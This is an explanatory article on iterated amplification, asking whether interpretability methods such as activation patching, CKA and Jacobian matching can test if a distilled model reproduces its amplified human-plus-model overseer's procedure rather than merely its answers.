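# Checking a distilled AI model against an overseer made of people and model calls

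## What is an amplified overseer, and what would it mean to copy it faithfully?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification, is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks too big for any one person to perform or judge. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current system. In the distillation step, the system, a neural network, learns to give the same answer on its own. If all goes well, repeating these steps enough times produces a system that can handle questions the person could not.

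The person together with the copies is the amplified overseer, and the network that learns from them is the distilled model. It is fairly easy to test whether the two give the same answers, at least on questions somebody has thought to ask, but much harder to test whether they reach them in the same way. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, offers ways to compare one network's workings with another's. But an amplified overseer is a procedure that a person carries out, so there is no single network to examine.

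### How the training works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that lack a ready training signal for machine learning. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs. But a plan for a city's transit system is too much for one person to take in and score, and waiting ten years to see how it performs is too slow. A person can often split such a problem into parts, however. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of defending a set of servers and routers, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact.

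Write H for the person and X for the model in training. Amplify^H(X) then stands for H and several copies of X working together. To answer a question Q, they go through these steps:

1. H thinks of a sub-question Q1 whose answer would help with Q.
2. A copy of X answers it, giving A1.
3. H and X repeat this until they have k sub-questions and k sub-answers, where k is a number the designers choose beforehand.
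4. H reads the sub-answers and decides on a final answer A.

The record of one such run is the transcript, (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A). X trains on the first and last entries only. By ordinary supervised learning it comes to predict A when given Q, and the sub-questions in between play no part in that training pair. (X does meet questions like Q1 elsewhere in its training, because the overseer will keep asking it such things, but each one arrives as a question in its own right with its own answer.)

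At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the simplest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help with simple questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. The overseer stays slightly more capable than X throughout. Each run splits a question only once, but the depth builds up over rounds because the sub-answers already reflect what X learned earlier.

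The ideal limit of this process is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the point where the process settles if X simply imitates the overseer, so that amplifying X no longer changes its answers. Reaching that point would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so no real distilled model is a copy of HCH. A real network learns from one person and a handful of calls to an imperfect model.

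The vocabulary has changed somewhat since 2018. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "amplified oversight" for any scheme that reduces questions too hard to supervise to ones that people can supervise, including schemes where one model points out the flaws in another's output. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes language models of up to 70 billion parameters trained with what it calls iterated distillation and amplification. There, amplification means spending more computation on an answer, for example by sampling several responses or checking them, and no person splits up the questions. The original version, with a person in the loop, is the harder case for interpretability.

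### A worked example: the wildcard sum

One task Christiano and colleagues used is small enough to work by hand. A function f assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. A question asks for the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where each star can be either digit. This pattern has four stars, so it matches 2⁴ = 16 strings.

The paper's appendix gives the rule for splitting such a question. The overseer replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, asks X for the sum over each resulting pattern, and adds the two sums. For `0**1**`, the sub-questions are `00*1**` and `01*1**`, which each have eight matching strings and whose sums we call S0 and S1. The transcript is (`0**1**`, `00*1**`, S0, `01*1**`, S1, S0 + S1). When a pattern has no stars left, the question is about the value of f on a single string, and the overseer gets the correct answer directly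 without asking X. Applying the rule until no stars remained would take sixteen lookups and fifteen additions, but the overseer does only one addition and relies on X's answers for the two halves.

Now suppose a network has learned to answer these questions. It need not split on the first star. It could split on the last one, getting a sum T0 for the strings that end in 0 and a sum T1 for those that end in 1. It could skip the halves altogether. Take an f that equals 1 on 000101, 001111 and 010101, equals −1 on 011110, and is 0 on the other twelve matching strings:

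| Procedure | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Split on the first star (the overseer's rule) | S0 = 2, S1 = 0 | 2 |
| Split on the last star | T0 = −1, T1 = 3 | 2 |
| Count the 1s, count the −1s, subtract | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| Add up all sixteen values at once | no partial sums | 2 |

The agreement is no accident of this particular f. Grouping and order make no difference to a sum, so the four procedures agree on every one of the 43,046,721 ways of giving values to the sixteen strings. A tester could go through the lot and never tell them apart. (This assumes that X answers the sub-questions correctly. If its value for S0 is off by one, so is the overseer's total, while a network that adds up all sixteen values is unaffected.)

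The 2018 set-up also gives a practical reason to expect X to learn something other than the overseer's rule. X receives the whole table of f, whereas H only ever looks at small parts of it, so X has enough information to total the values in one go. Christiano and colleagues expected that the learned procedure would generally not mirror the decomposition. X may even learn a method that a person would not think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. People would use simple carries, but the network used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

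### What the 2018 experiment found

Besides the wildcard sum, Christiano and colleagues tried four toy problems. These were repeatedly applying a permutation, evaluating a variable defined through a chain of other variables, finding the shortest path through a directed graph, and finding the label that belongs to a tree in a forest. A hard-coded algorithm played the role of H in place of a person. OpenAI explained that a real person would have brought complications that the team wanted to leave for later.

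The networks learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than networks that learned from the correct answers. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to its expert, the splitting algorithm, depending on the task (10,000 for the wildcard sum), while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

Those two numbers count different things, though. X itself went through somewhat more training steps than the supervised network did, on answers produced with the help of a second network that had learned to imitate H. The method saved the expert's time, which is a real gain if the expert is a person, because that time is the scarce resource. But Christiano and colleagues were clear that this result did not show whether people can split up messy, realistic problems. The results are also all accuracies, so they show that X answered correctly but not how it did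 so.

### Three things "faithful" can mean

Behavioural agreement means giving the same outputs on the same inputs. Every procedure in the table above agrees behaviourally with the overseer.

Mechanistic faithfulness means reaching the same outputs by the same internal procedure. By that standard, only a network that computes S0 and S1 and then adds them is a faithful copy. The term comes from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), which addresses a narrower concern about transcoders, simplified models that researchers train to predict the output of one layer of a network. A transcoder can predict that output well and still compute it differently, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different steps.

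Olah built an example where this happens. The original network computed absolute values, using one unit for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. When a single data point made up about 5% of the transcoder's training data, the transcoder developed a unit that responded specifically to that point and produced the matching output, in effect memorising the answer. The original network had no such unit. Olah presented this as an informal note that deserves low confidence, and the example is tiny. Still, the transcoder computed its answer differently, even though a transcoder has to match the original network after every layer it replaces. A distilled model only has to match the overseer's final answer, so it has far more room to reach that answer in a different way.

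Machine learning most often uses "faithful" in another sense, to describe explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour on a particular input. Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they turn down a loan, listing the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that even two tests of this one kind of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the words that an explanation picks out are enough by themselves to support the model's prediction, and the other checks whether the prediction suffers when those words are missing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible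 ones, since fluent and persuasive text can still misdescribe the computation behind an answer.

The wildcard sum illustrates the difference. Suppose a distilled model totals all sixteen values at once and, when asked how it got its answer, describes doing exactly that. The explanation is faithful to the model, but the model is not mechanistically faithful to the overseer, which splits the pattern at the first star. If the model replied instead that it had split the pattern at the first star, its explanation would match the overseer's procedure but would be false about its own.

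(To make matters worse, researchers who look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a given task, also speak of "faithfulness". Sharkey and colleagues define it there as how closely the circuit approximates the behaviour of the whole network. That is behavioural agreement under another name.)

### Why the difference matters

If a network adds up all sixteen values and the overseer adds the sums of two halves, they give the same answer on every input, so the difference in method doesn't matter to anyone who uses the answers. A difference in method becomes a problem when two procedures agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others.

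For example, suppose a network counts the 1s among the matching strings with a counter that cannot go past 8, then subtracts the number of −1s. It is always right when f has at most eight non-zero values, but if f equals 1 everywhere, it answers 8 where the overseer answers 16. Christiano and colleagues would have caught this fault because their test tables ranged from 8 to 64 non-zero values. But for realistic questions, no one can list all the ways future inputs might differ from past ones.

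Real networks do this too. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training data. One checked whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other checked whether they were properly nested. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh data of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings like `())(`, which have equal numbers but bad nesting. Some networks classified these strings by count, others by nesting, and a smaller group by the first symbol alone. The first-symbol rule gets half of the negative examples in the familiar data wrong, so the networks in that group cannot have been using it there. They switched to it only on unfamiliar inputs, so testing on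 familiar strings could not have revealed it.

The effect has been known for some time in language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

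None of these networks learned from an amplified overseer, and the parentheses task was deliberately ambiguous. But a distilled model also trains on answers that many procedures fit. The worry already exists for ordinary distillation, where a network learns to copy the outputs of a larger teacher network. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) warns that the copy may use different heuristics from its teacher's and generalise worse as a result.

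### Looking inside a network

Since tests of behaviour can miss such differences, researchers look inside the network. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation in a language model as the list of numbers held at a given layer for a given token, which is a word or piece of a word.

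A probe is a simple model trained to predict some fact from those activations. For the wildcard network, one could train a probe to predict S0. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about S0, but the network may not use that information. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating a probe's success as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test.

Li and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. They could often predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings from its attention patterns, which record how strongly the network draws on each symbol. Yet disabling those patterns made some networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so the patterns had been interfering with the rule even though they helped predict it.

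Activation patching is the causal test, and it needs two inputs and three runs. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with Paris, and the second uses "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with Rome. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers Paris, that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still answers Rome, the relevant information is somewhere else.

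The same trick would distinguish the procedures in the table. We could run a wildcard network on the earlier f, where S0 is 2 and S1 is 0, and overwrite the activation that supposedly holds S0 with its value from a run on another function where S0 is 5. A network that adds the two halves should then answer 5. If the network splits on the last star instead, no activation represents S0, so no overwrite would reliably have this effect.

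## What does a mechanistic comparison of two networks require?

In the standard case, both systems are networks. They may be a teacher network and the smaller student that learned from it, two versions of one model, or a single layer and the transcoder that stands in for it. To tell whether the two work in the same way, researchers need four things:

1. They need to read each system's intermediate states. In a network, these are the activations.
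2. They need a correspondence, which says which part of one system to compare with which part of the other.
3. They need to be able to change a state, run the rest of the computation again and see what happens to the output.
4. Ideally, they also know how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The table of these responses is the Jacobian.

Comparing the mechanisms of two networks is often impossible without their intermediate states. In the wildcard sum, only the partial sums distinguish a network that splits on the first star from one that splits on the last. Intermediate states are easy to get from a network, because anyone with the weights can run it on any input and record every activation.

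Finding the correspondence is harder. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers, while its distilled copy DistilGPT-2 has six, so it isn't obvious which layer goes with which. The numbers each layer computes, called activations, can't be compared one by one either, because two networks can hold the same information in a different order or on a different scale. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), avoids this second problem by testing whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, applied CKA to GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The late layers scored 0.31 when matched by number and 0.79 when matched by relative depth, so a poor choice of correspondence can make two networks look more different than they are.

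Another approach matches parts of the two networks by the effect of disabling them. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) worked with attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They disabled each head in turn, measured how far accuracy fell, and paired student heads with teacher heads that produced similar drops. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, and disabling two heads could easily lower accuracy equally for unrelated reasons. But the pairing did matter. When they trained a student to make its heads resemble randomly chosen teacher heads, its accuracy on one task fell to 63%, from 72% before any training.

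Similar activations can still play different roles, so researchers also need to change activations and compare the effects. Activation patching is one way to do this, and interchange interventions extend it to comparisons with an algorithm. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built simplified replacements for parts of a language model, adding corrections for a given prompt until every activation and output matched the original exactly. They point out that even an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism, so they measure mechanistic faithfulness by changing a state in both models and checking whether the effects agree. The replacements predicted effects fairly well a few layers after the change, but much worse many layers after it.

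The Jacobian is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, or how fast output i changes as input j changes. It is most useful for a single step of a computation. In the wildcard sum, raising any of the sixteen values by one raises the answer by one, whichever star the network splits on. The Jacobian of the whole computation is a row of sixteen ones for both procedures, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

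### Olah's absolute-value layer

Olah's toy model shows in detail how matching outputs can fail and what the Jacobian adds. The input x is a list of numbers, and the original layer replaces each one with its absolute value:

yᵢ = abs(xᵢ) = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If xᵢ is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4.

The transcoder learns to predict y from x using features, units that each respond to some pattern in the input and add some pattern to the output. Training also penalises active features, because a prediction is easier to read when only a few features contribute to it. Olah first used random inputs, in which each number was either 0 or between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned the original solution, with one feature for each ReLU.

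When one input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...], made up 5% of the data, the memorising feature appeared. It adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in x, and λ and b are constants learned in training. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum on p is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature outputs [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...], which is correct. If only one of the three numbers is non-zero, the sum is at most 1 and the feature stays off. Handling p takes three active units in the original layer but only one memorising feature, so the penalty on active features favours memorisation. In Olah's tests, memorisation depended on the product of how often p recurred and how heavily training penalised active features.

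At p the two systems give the same output, but they respond differently to a small change. Suppose the first input drops from 1 to 0.9. The original layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The memorising feature computes ReLU(2.9 − 2) = 0.9 for all three, so the transcoder outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 unless other features make up the difference. Each output of the original layer depends only on the corresponding input, so the top-left 3×3 block of its Jacobian is the identity matrix, while the memorising feature's block has 1 in all nine entries.

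### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's remedy is to penalise this difference during training. If J₁ is the original layer's Jacobian and J₂ the transcoder's, the penalty is

‖J₁ − J₂‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables. In the example, the six entries off the diagonal each differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million entries for every data point, which makes the full table expensive. Olah therefore uses a cheaper form that gives the same result on average:

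E_v K‖J₁v − J₂v‖²

Here v is a random list of numbers, K is a constant, and E_v means the average over many choices of v. Multiplying each table by v gives a single list, and backpropagation, the standard routine for computing derivatives in a network, can compute that list without writing out the table. We can check the formula on the example by making each entry of v 1 or −1 at random, in which case K is 1. The squared difference is 12 when the first three entries of v have the same sign, and 4 otherwise. Two of the eight sign combinations match, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6, as before.

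With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly off. Both solutions give the right output at p, and memorising previously had the lower loss because it needed fewer active features. But it has the wrong Jacobian, so the new penalty raises its loss above that of the other solution.

Olah also argues more generally that comparing weights directly doesn't work well, because many different sets of weights can make a layer compute the same function. For example, shuffling the layer's units, or doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change the function. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer also stays the same under these changes, because it is a sum of products of input and output weights over the active units.

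Olah doesn't claim that this is the ideal solution. Training may lower the penalty in unintended ways. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to the training loss, but it can still change the Jacobian a lot. A perfect match wouldn't be desirable either. Olah believes that real networks represent more concepts than they have units, and spread each concept over several units. If a concept uses ten units, the Jacobian should show one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones for other things those units help represent. A good transcoder doesn't need to copy the weak ones.

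*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how closely existing transcoders match the Jacobian in real models. For one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the agreement was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Nearly all of it came from features that copy a single unit of the original layer, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. In the later layers, however, keeping only the original layer's most active units gave similar or only slightly better scores. So at least part of the gap probably comes from leaving out weakly active units rather than from introducing a new mechanism.

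### What access to every step buys

Olah argues that there is a limit to how wrong a transcoder can be, because it has to predict the network's true state after a single layer. He compares this to sorting. Selection sort and bubble sort both turn 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, which finishes this list in one swap. Bubble sort swaps neighbours, so it passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 first. Olah says that if the two had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

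"Probably" is needed because the memorising transcoder differed from the original within one layer. But access to every step confines each difference to a single step, where there is much less room for it.

### Replacing two steps with one

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a more flexible kind in which a feature reads the network's state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The resulting circuits are much simpler, because a language model often carries the same concept through several layers and one feature can now represent it across all of them. The transcoder still has to reproduce every layer's output. They hoped this would help keep its mechanism close to the original network's, but warned that they could not guarantee it.

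*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example where it didn't. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four units:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are both 1 and so is i. If d changes to −1, h becomes 0 and so does i.

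The researchers trained a per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder on all sixteen possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The per-layer version computed i from e, f, g and h, as the network does. The cross-layer version had no active features in the second layer, and eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four were each active for one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and added the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four were active when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the results that didn't apply.

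This also shows a limit of the sorting comparison. The cross-layer transcoder matched the network's state after each layer on every possible input, but still used a different procedure. It could match both states without computing the second from the first.

The training penalty helps to explain why. Every active feature adds to the penalty, but the increase is relatively small when an active feature writes to one more layer. In the usual formula, a feature's penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining its output weights for all layers. A feature that writes equally to four layers therefore adds roughly twice as much penalty as a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would add four times as much.

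Real language models show signs of the same thing. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while a per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let training divide a fixed total of active features among the 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. An even split would have given each layer 10. The third layer received 13.8, although it is easy to reproduce, and the last received 0.9. Most of the total went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce, so the advantage of using early features explains only part of how training divided them.

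The choice of transcoder can also change a researcher's conclusions. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the completion appears to come partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs and partly from memorisation, while with cross-layer transcoders it appears to come from memorisation alone. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer version could be correct, but the verb features also responded to other lists of verbs and changed the model's output when the researchers adjusted them.

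The cross-layer transcoder's circuit wrongly predicts the effects of interventions, even on the original sixteen inputs. If we disable the second layer's only unit, the network can no longer compute i. A researcher who trusted the circuit would expect no effect, because it has no active feature in that layer. So an unfaithful circuit can matter even if it makes no wrong predictions about new inputs. The objection that only such predictions matter has some merit, since splitting the wildcard sum on a different star does no harm. We could test the circuit on new inputs by giving the toy network numbers other than 1 and −1 and seeing whether the cross-layer transcoder fails where the per-layer one succeeds.

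### How much students reorganise

When a student learns from a teacher network, researchers can read the states of both, test correspondences between them and intervene on either one. Studies that have done this find a lot of reorganisation.

DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 and was then trained partly to match GPT-2's outputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked in it for two circuits that earlier researchers found in GPT-2. One completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 is correct 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than picking one of the two names at random. In GPT-2, certain heads in the last three layers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Some heads in DistilGPT-2 had similar attention patterns, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none of them favoured the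 right name. Comparing attention patterns alone could have led the researchers to conclude that the mechanism had survived.

The other circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The student does this nearly as well as its teacher, at 87.3% against 94.0%. GPT-2 uses a head in layer 9 to compare the years, and DistilGPT-2 has a head in layer 4 with almost the same attention pattern (a correlation of 0.945). Faumi and Sumanathilaka showed that this important part had moved, but they did not trace the full chain of causes in the student, so they did not show that the whole circuit had survived.

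In *Distilled Circuits*, the same two heads turn up in a different task, continuing a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. They attend to the last number and help to produce the next. The resemblance may owe something to DistilGPT-2's starting point, since it inherited half of its teacher's layers. Other parts changed more. One teacher head had no counterpart in the student, and two of the teacher's layers appeared to have merged into one. The student also depended much more on the heads that remained. The table gives the fall in each model's preference for the correct answer when the researchers disabled one head:

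| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the final position | 42% | 73% |
| Helps find the next number | 35% | 78% |

The researchers also devised an alignment score, which compares the activations of matched components and how much each one matters to the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.95 on the number task, while BERT and its distilled copy scored 0.89, even though BERT and its copy were closer in performance. A high score also doesn't guarantee that both models can do the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 on the task with Mary and John, which DistilGPT-2 can't do.

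Standard distillation rewards matching outputs, so it puts little pressure on a student to copy its teacher's internals. Wadhwa and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding similar internals too. They used a Llama 3 teacher with 8 billion parameters and a student with 1 billion, on a task that required remembering which object was in which box. Training on outputs alone raised the student's accuracy from 68% to between 73% and 76%, depending on the training method and how much of the student they retrained. The CKA score between matched heads rose only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.41. When they also rewarded similar activations in those heads, accuracy reached 77% and CKA rose to 0.71.

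Because training aims to raise the CKA score, their causal test is more informative than a higher score. They intervened on each matched head and ranked the heads by their effect on the answer. The correlation between the student's ranking and the teacher's was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on outputs alone, and 0.55 after training on both outputs and internals. Training on internals brought the student closer to the teacher, but it was still far from a copy. The method requires a teacher with accessible weights, a circuit that researchers have already identified, and a student that can already do the task to some extent.

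## Which of these requirements does the overseer fail?

The overseer's parts are very different: a person, several calls to a model, and the text that passes between them. Each run also depends on a tree of earlier questions, from which X learned its sub-answers. The table applies the four requirements to each part.

| Part of the overseer | Read its states | Match it to the distilled model | Change it and rerun | Take its Jacobian |
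|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Only what they say or write | No known way | Only by changing what they read | No |
| One call to X | Yes | Yes, but it answers a different question | Yes | Yes, until X picks its words |
| The messages | Yes | Possibly, one message to one internal state | Yes | No, words don't vary smoothly |
| The whole tree | Only if someone carries it out in full | Not layer by layer | Between steps | No |

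The claim that nobody can compare a network with such an overseer combines three separate objections. Each is partly true, but none rules out every kind of comparison. The first is that a person's internal states can't be read or reset. The second is that the parts don't correspond, because the distilled model uses a single pass while the overseer uses many, joined by text and human decisions. The third is that the overseer has no fixed mechanism, because people vary and the model they consult changes every round.

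### The person's hidden states

Researchers can't record a person's internal states or repeat a run exactly, as they can with a network, but they can still learn something about how a person works. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* describes two ways to do this.

Asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem brings out some of their partial solutions. This only works for slow, deliberate tasks, and people sometimes report what they think they did instead of what they actually did. The method suits H's job fairly well, since H works slowly and already writes down the sub-questions.

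The other way is to measure time. In a 1966 experiment by Sternberg, people memorised a short list and then pressed a button to show whether a test item was on it. Each extra item on the list added about the same delay, whether or not the test item was on it. If people had stopped at the first match, each extra item would have added only about half as much delay when the test item was on the list, because on average they would have searched about half the list. So people seem to search the whole list every time, although it doesn't feel like searching.

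Buller argues in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that such timings can't favour one procedure over its rivals unless each type of step corresponds to a particular type of brain state, so researchers would have to study the brain as well. Even if he is wrong, timings and spoken reports only give researchers evidence about which steps a person took, not a state they can overwrite. Researchers also can't reset H, who will remember the question when asked it again.

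But the overseer doesn't always need a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Alan Turing based his model of a computer on an idealised person following a symbolic procedure, and argued that a machine could reproduce any such procedure. H's rule for the wildcard sum is such a procedure and takes only a few lines of code. In the 2018 experiment, X and the network that imitated H produced the training answers without a person, so researchers could have read and overwritten every state in that overseer. Hubinger also allows the model to replace the person some of the time, for example when the model is confident.

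Realistic questions are harder to hand over to code. If H is choosing between two designs for a transit system, the sub-answers might cover cost, usefulness and risk, and H must decide how much each matters. Christiano and colleagues point out that there is no outside measure of a good answer in such cases. The standard is implicit in how H combines the sub-answers. H's hidden states therefore matter most when nobody can write them out as a rule.

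### One pass against many

Even if code replaces the person, the overseer still consists of several passes through a network with something else in between, while the distilled model is a single pass. In the 2018 experiment, producing one training answer took 3 to 10 calls to X and the same number to the network that imitated H.

Some parts of the two systems match. X encodes the table of f in six layers, then answers a question about it in three more. The overseer encodes the table once and reuses the result for both sub-questions. The distilled model encodes the same table with almost the same weights, so comparing this stage would give a high score, but we would learn very little from it.

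We could also compare the three answering layers when X answers `00*1**` for the overseer and when it answers `0**1**` on its own. Here too, a resemblance would be hard to interpret, because a network that splits every pattern in half would treat the two questions alike, and so would a network that adds up all the matching values at once. Comparing one call with another also leaves out how the calls fit together, which is what makes up the overseer's procedure.

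However, a correspondence can pair different kinds of things. An entire call to X could correspond to a single activation in the distilled model, provided that the activation holds S0. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book on computation and the mind, Pylyshyn lets a series of steps count as one step if it takes the same amount of computation whatever the input. This excludes a loop that runs longer on some inputs than on others. He calls two procedures that match under this rule complexity equivalent, and treats the match as necessary but not sufficient for having the same algorithm.

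A call to X passes this test because it uses the same layers for a pattern with one star as for one with six. The whole tree fails because a pattern with n stars takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, so four stars need 15 and six need 63. Even if the branches ran in parallel, the time would grow by one level for each star. On Pylyshyn's criterion, the distilled model could therefore share an algorithm with a single run of the overseer, but not with the whole tree as a person would work through it.

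The full recursion tree is an odd target in any case, because nobody ran it. Christiano and colleagues say that running it would have been inefficient for all five of their tasks.

### Editing the messages

Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that, for philosophers of science, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, how they affect one another, and how their organisation produces the result. On the account of causation they describe, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. None of this requires weights, so an overseer has a mechanism in this sense. Its parts are people, model calls and messages, and the messages are easy to change.

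In the wildcard sum, X reports S0 = 2 and S1 = 0, and H answers 2. If we change the first message to 5 before H reads it, H will answer 5. This is the same test as activation patching, except that we overwrite a message instead of an activation.

Editing gets more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers. The shortest-path task from 2018 works like this. To find the distance from x to y, H asks X for the first point on the route. If X answers z, H checks that z is next to x, asks for the distance from z to y, and adds one. Suppose that distance is 3, so the answer is 4. Now we change z to w, another neighbour of x that is 5 steps from y. There are two ways to go on:

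- If we let the run continue, H asks about w instead, hears 5 and answers 6.
- If we keep the rest of the transcript as it was, H still reads 3 and answers 4.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Changing z affects the answer only by changing the next question, so a researcher has to rerun everything after a message to see its whole effect. If we had changed z to a point that isn't next to x, H would have returned a question mark, which the 2018 code uses to mark inconsistent sub-answers. A person might do the same, or might quietly ignore the strange message, so edited messages need to be believable.

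Memory also interferes with testing a real person, because someone who has seen the original message can't read the edited one fresh. Researchers could give the two versions to different people and compare how often each group reaches each answer. This would take many more runs than patching a network, but it would still be an intervention because the definition allows for a change in probability.

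The messages also limit what researchers can learn by intervening inside a call. If they overwrite an activation in the copy of X that is working on `00*1**` and it still outputs 2, H reads the same 2 and the final answer doesn't change. Jacobian matching therefore fails for the whole overseer, even when code plays the part of H. In the wildcard task, X has a separate symbol for each whole number, so a tiny change to an activation usually leaves the symbol unchanged and occasionally switches it to another. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the symbol switches. A network on its own also picks a symbol at the end, but researchers can use the scores it gives each symbol, whereas H receives only the symbol that X picks.

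### A moving target

During training, X learns from an overseer that contains X, so every improvement in X also changes the overseer. Christiano and colleagues slowed these changes by using an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training batches. They also had to keep updating the network that imitated H, because the sub-answers it received kept changing. X trained on each question and answer about ten times before they discarded the pair, so at any moment it was learning from a mixture of slightly different overseers.

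Researchers can easily keep the target fixed by saving a copy of X's weights and using it in every later run, just as they compare other networks at a fixed point in training. They still have to choose which copy to use, which could be the one that produced the last training answers or the finished model. The choice could matter when they compare activations.

The overseer's changing weights matter much less for a comparison of steps. In the wildcard task, the splitting rule was the same in the first round as in the last, and only the accuracy of S0 and S1 improved. The overseer therefore followed a fixed procedure even though its weights kept changing.

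A person's procedure may be less stable. H's job changes as X improves, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that H might eventually leave even the choice of sub-questions to X. People also differ in how they work. One might begin the transit question with costs, another with the neighbourhoods that have no service. Written instructions could reduce this variation but wouldn't eliminate it. A network that learned from twenty people might end up with a procedure that none of them used. Researchers would then have to compare it with a range of procedures, and they would need many transcripts to establish that range.

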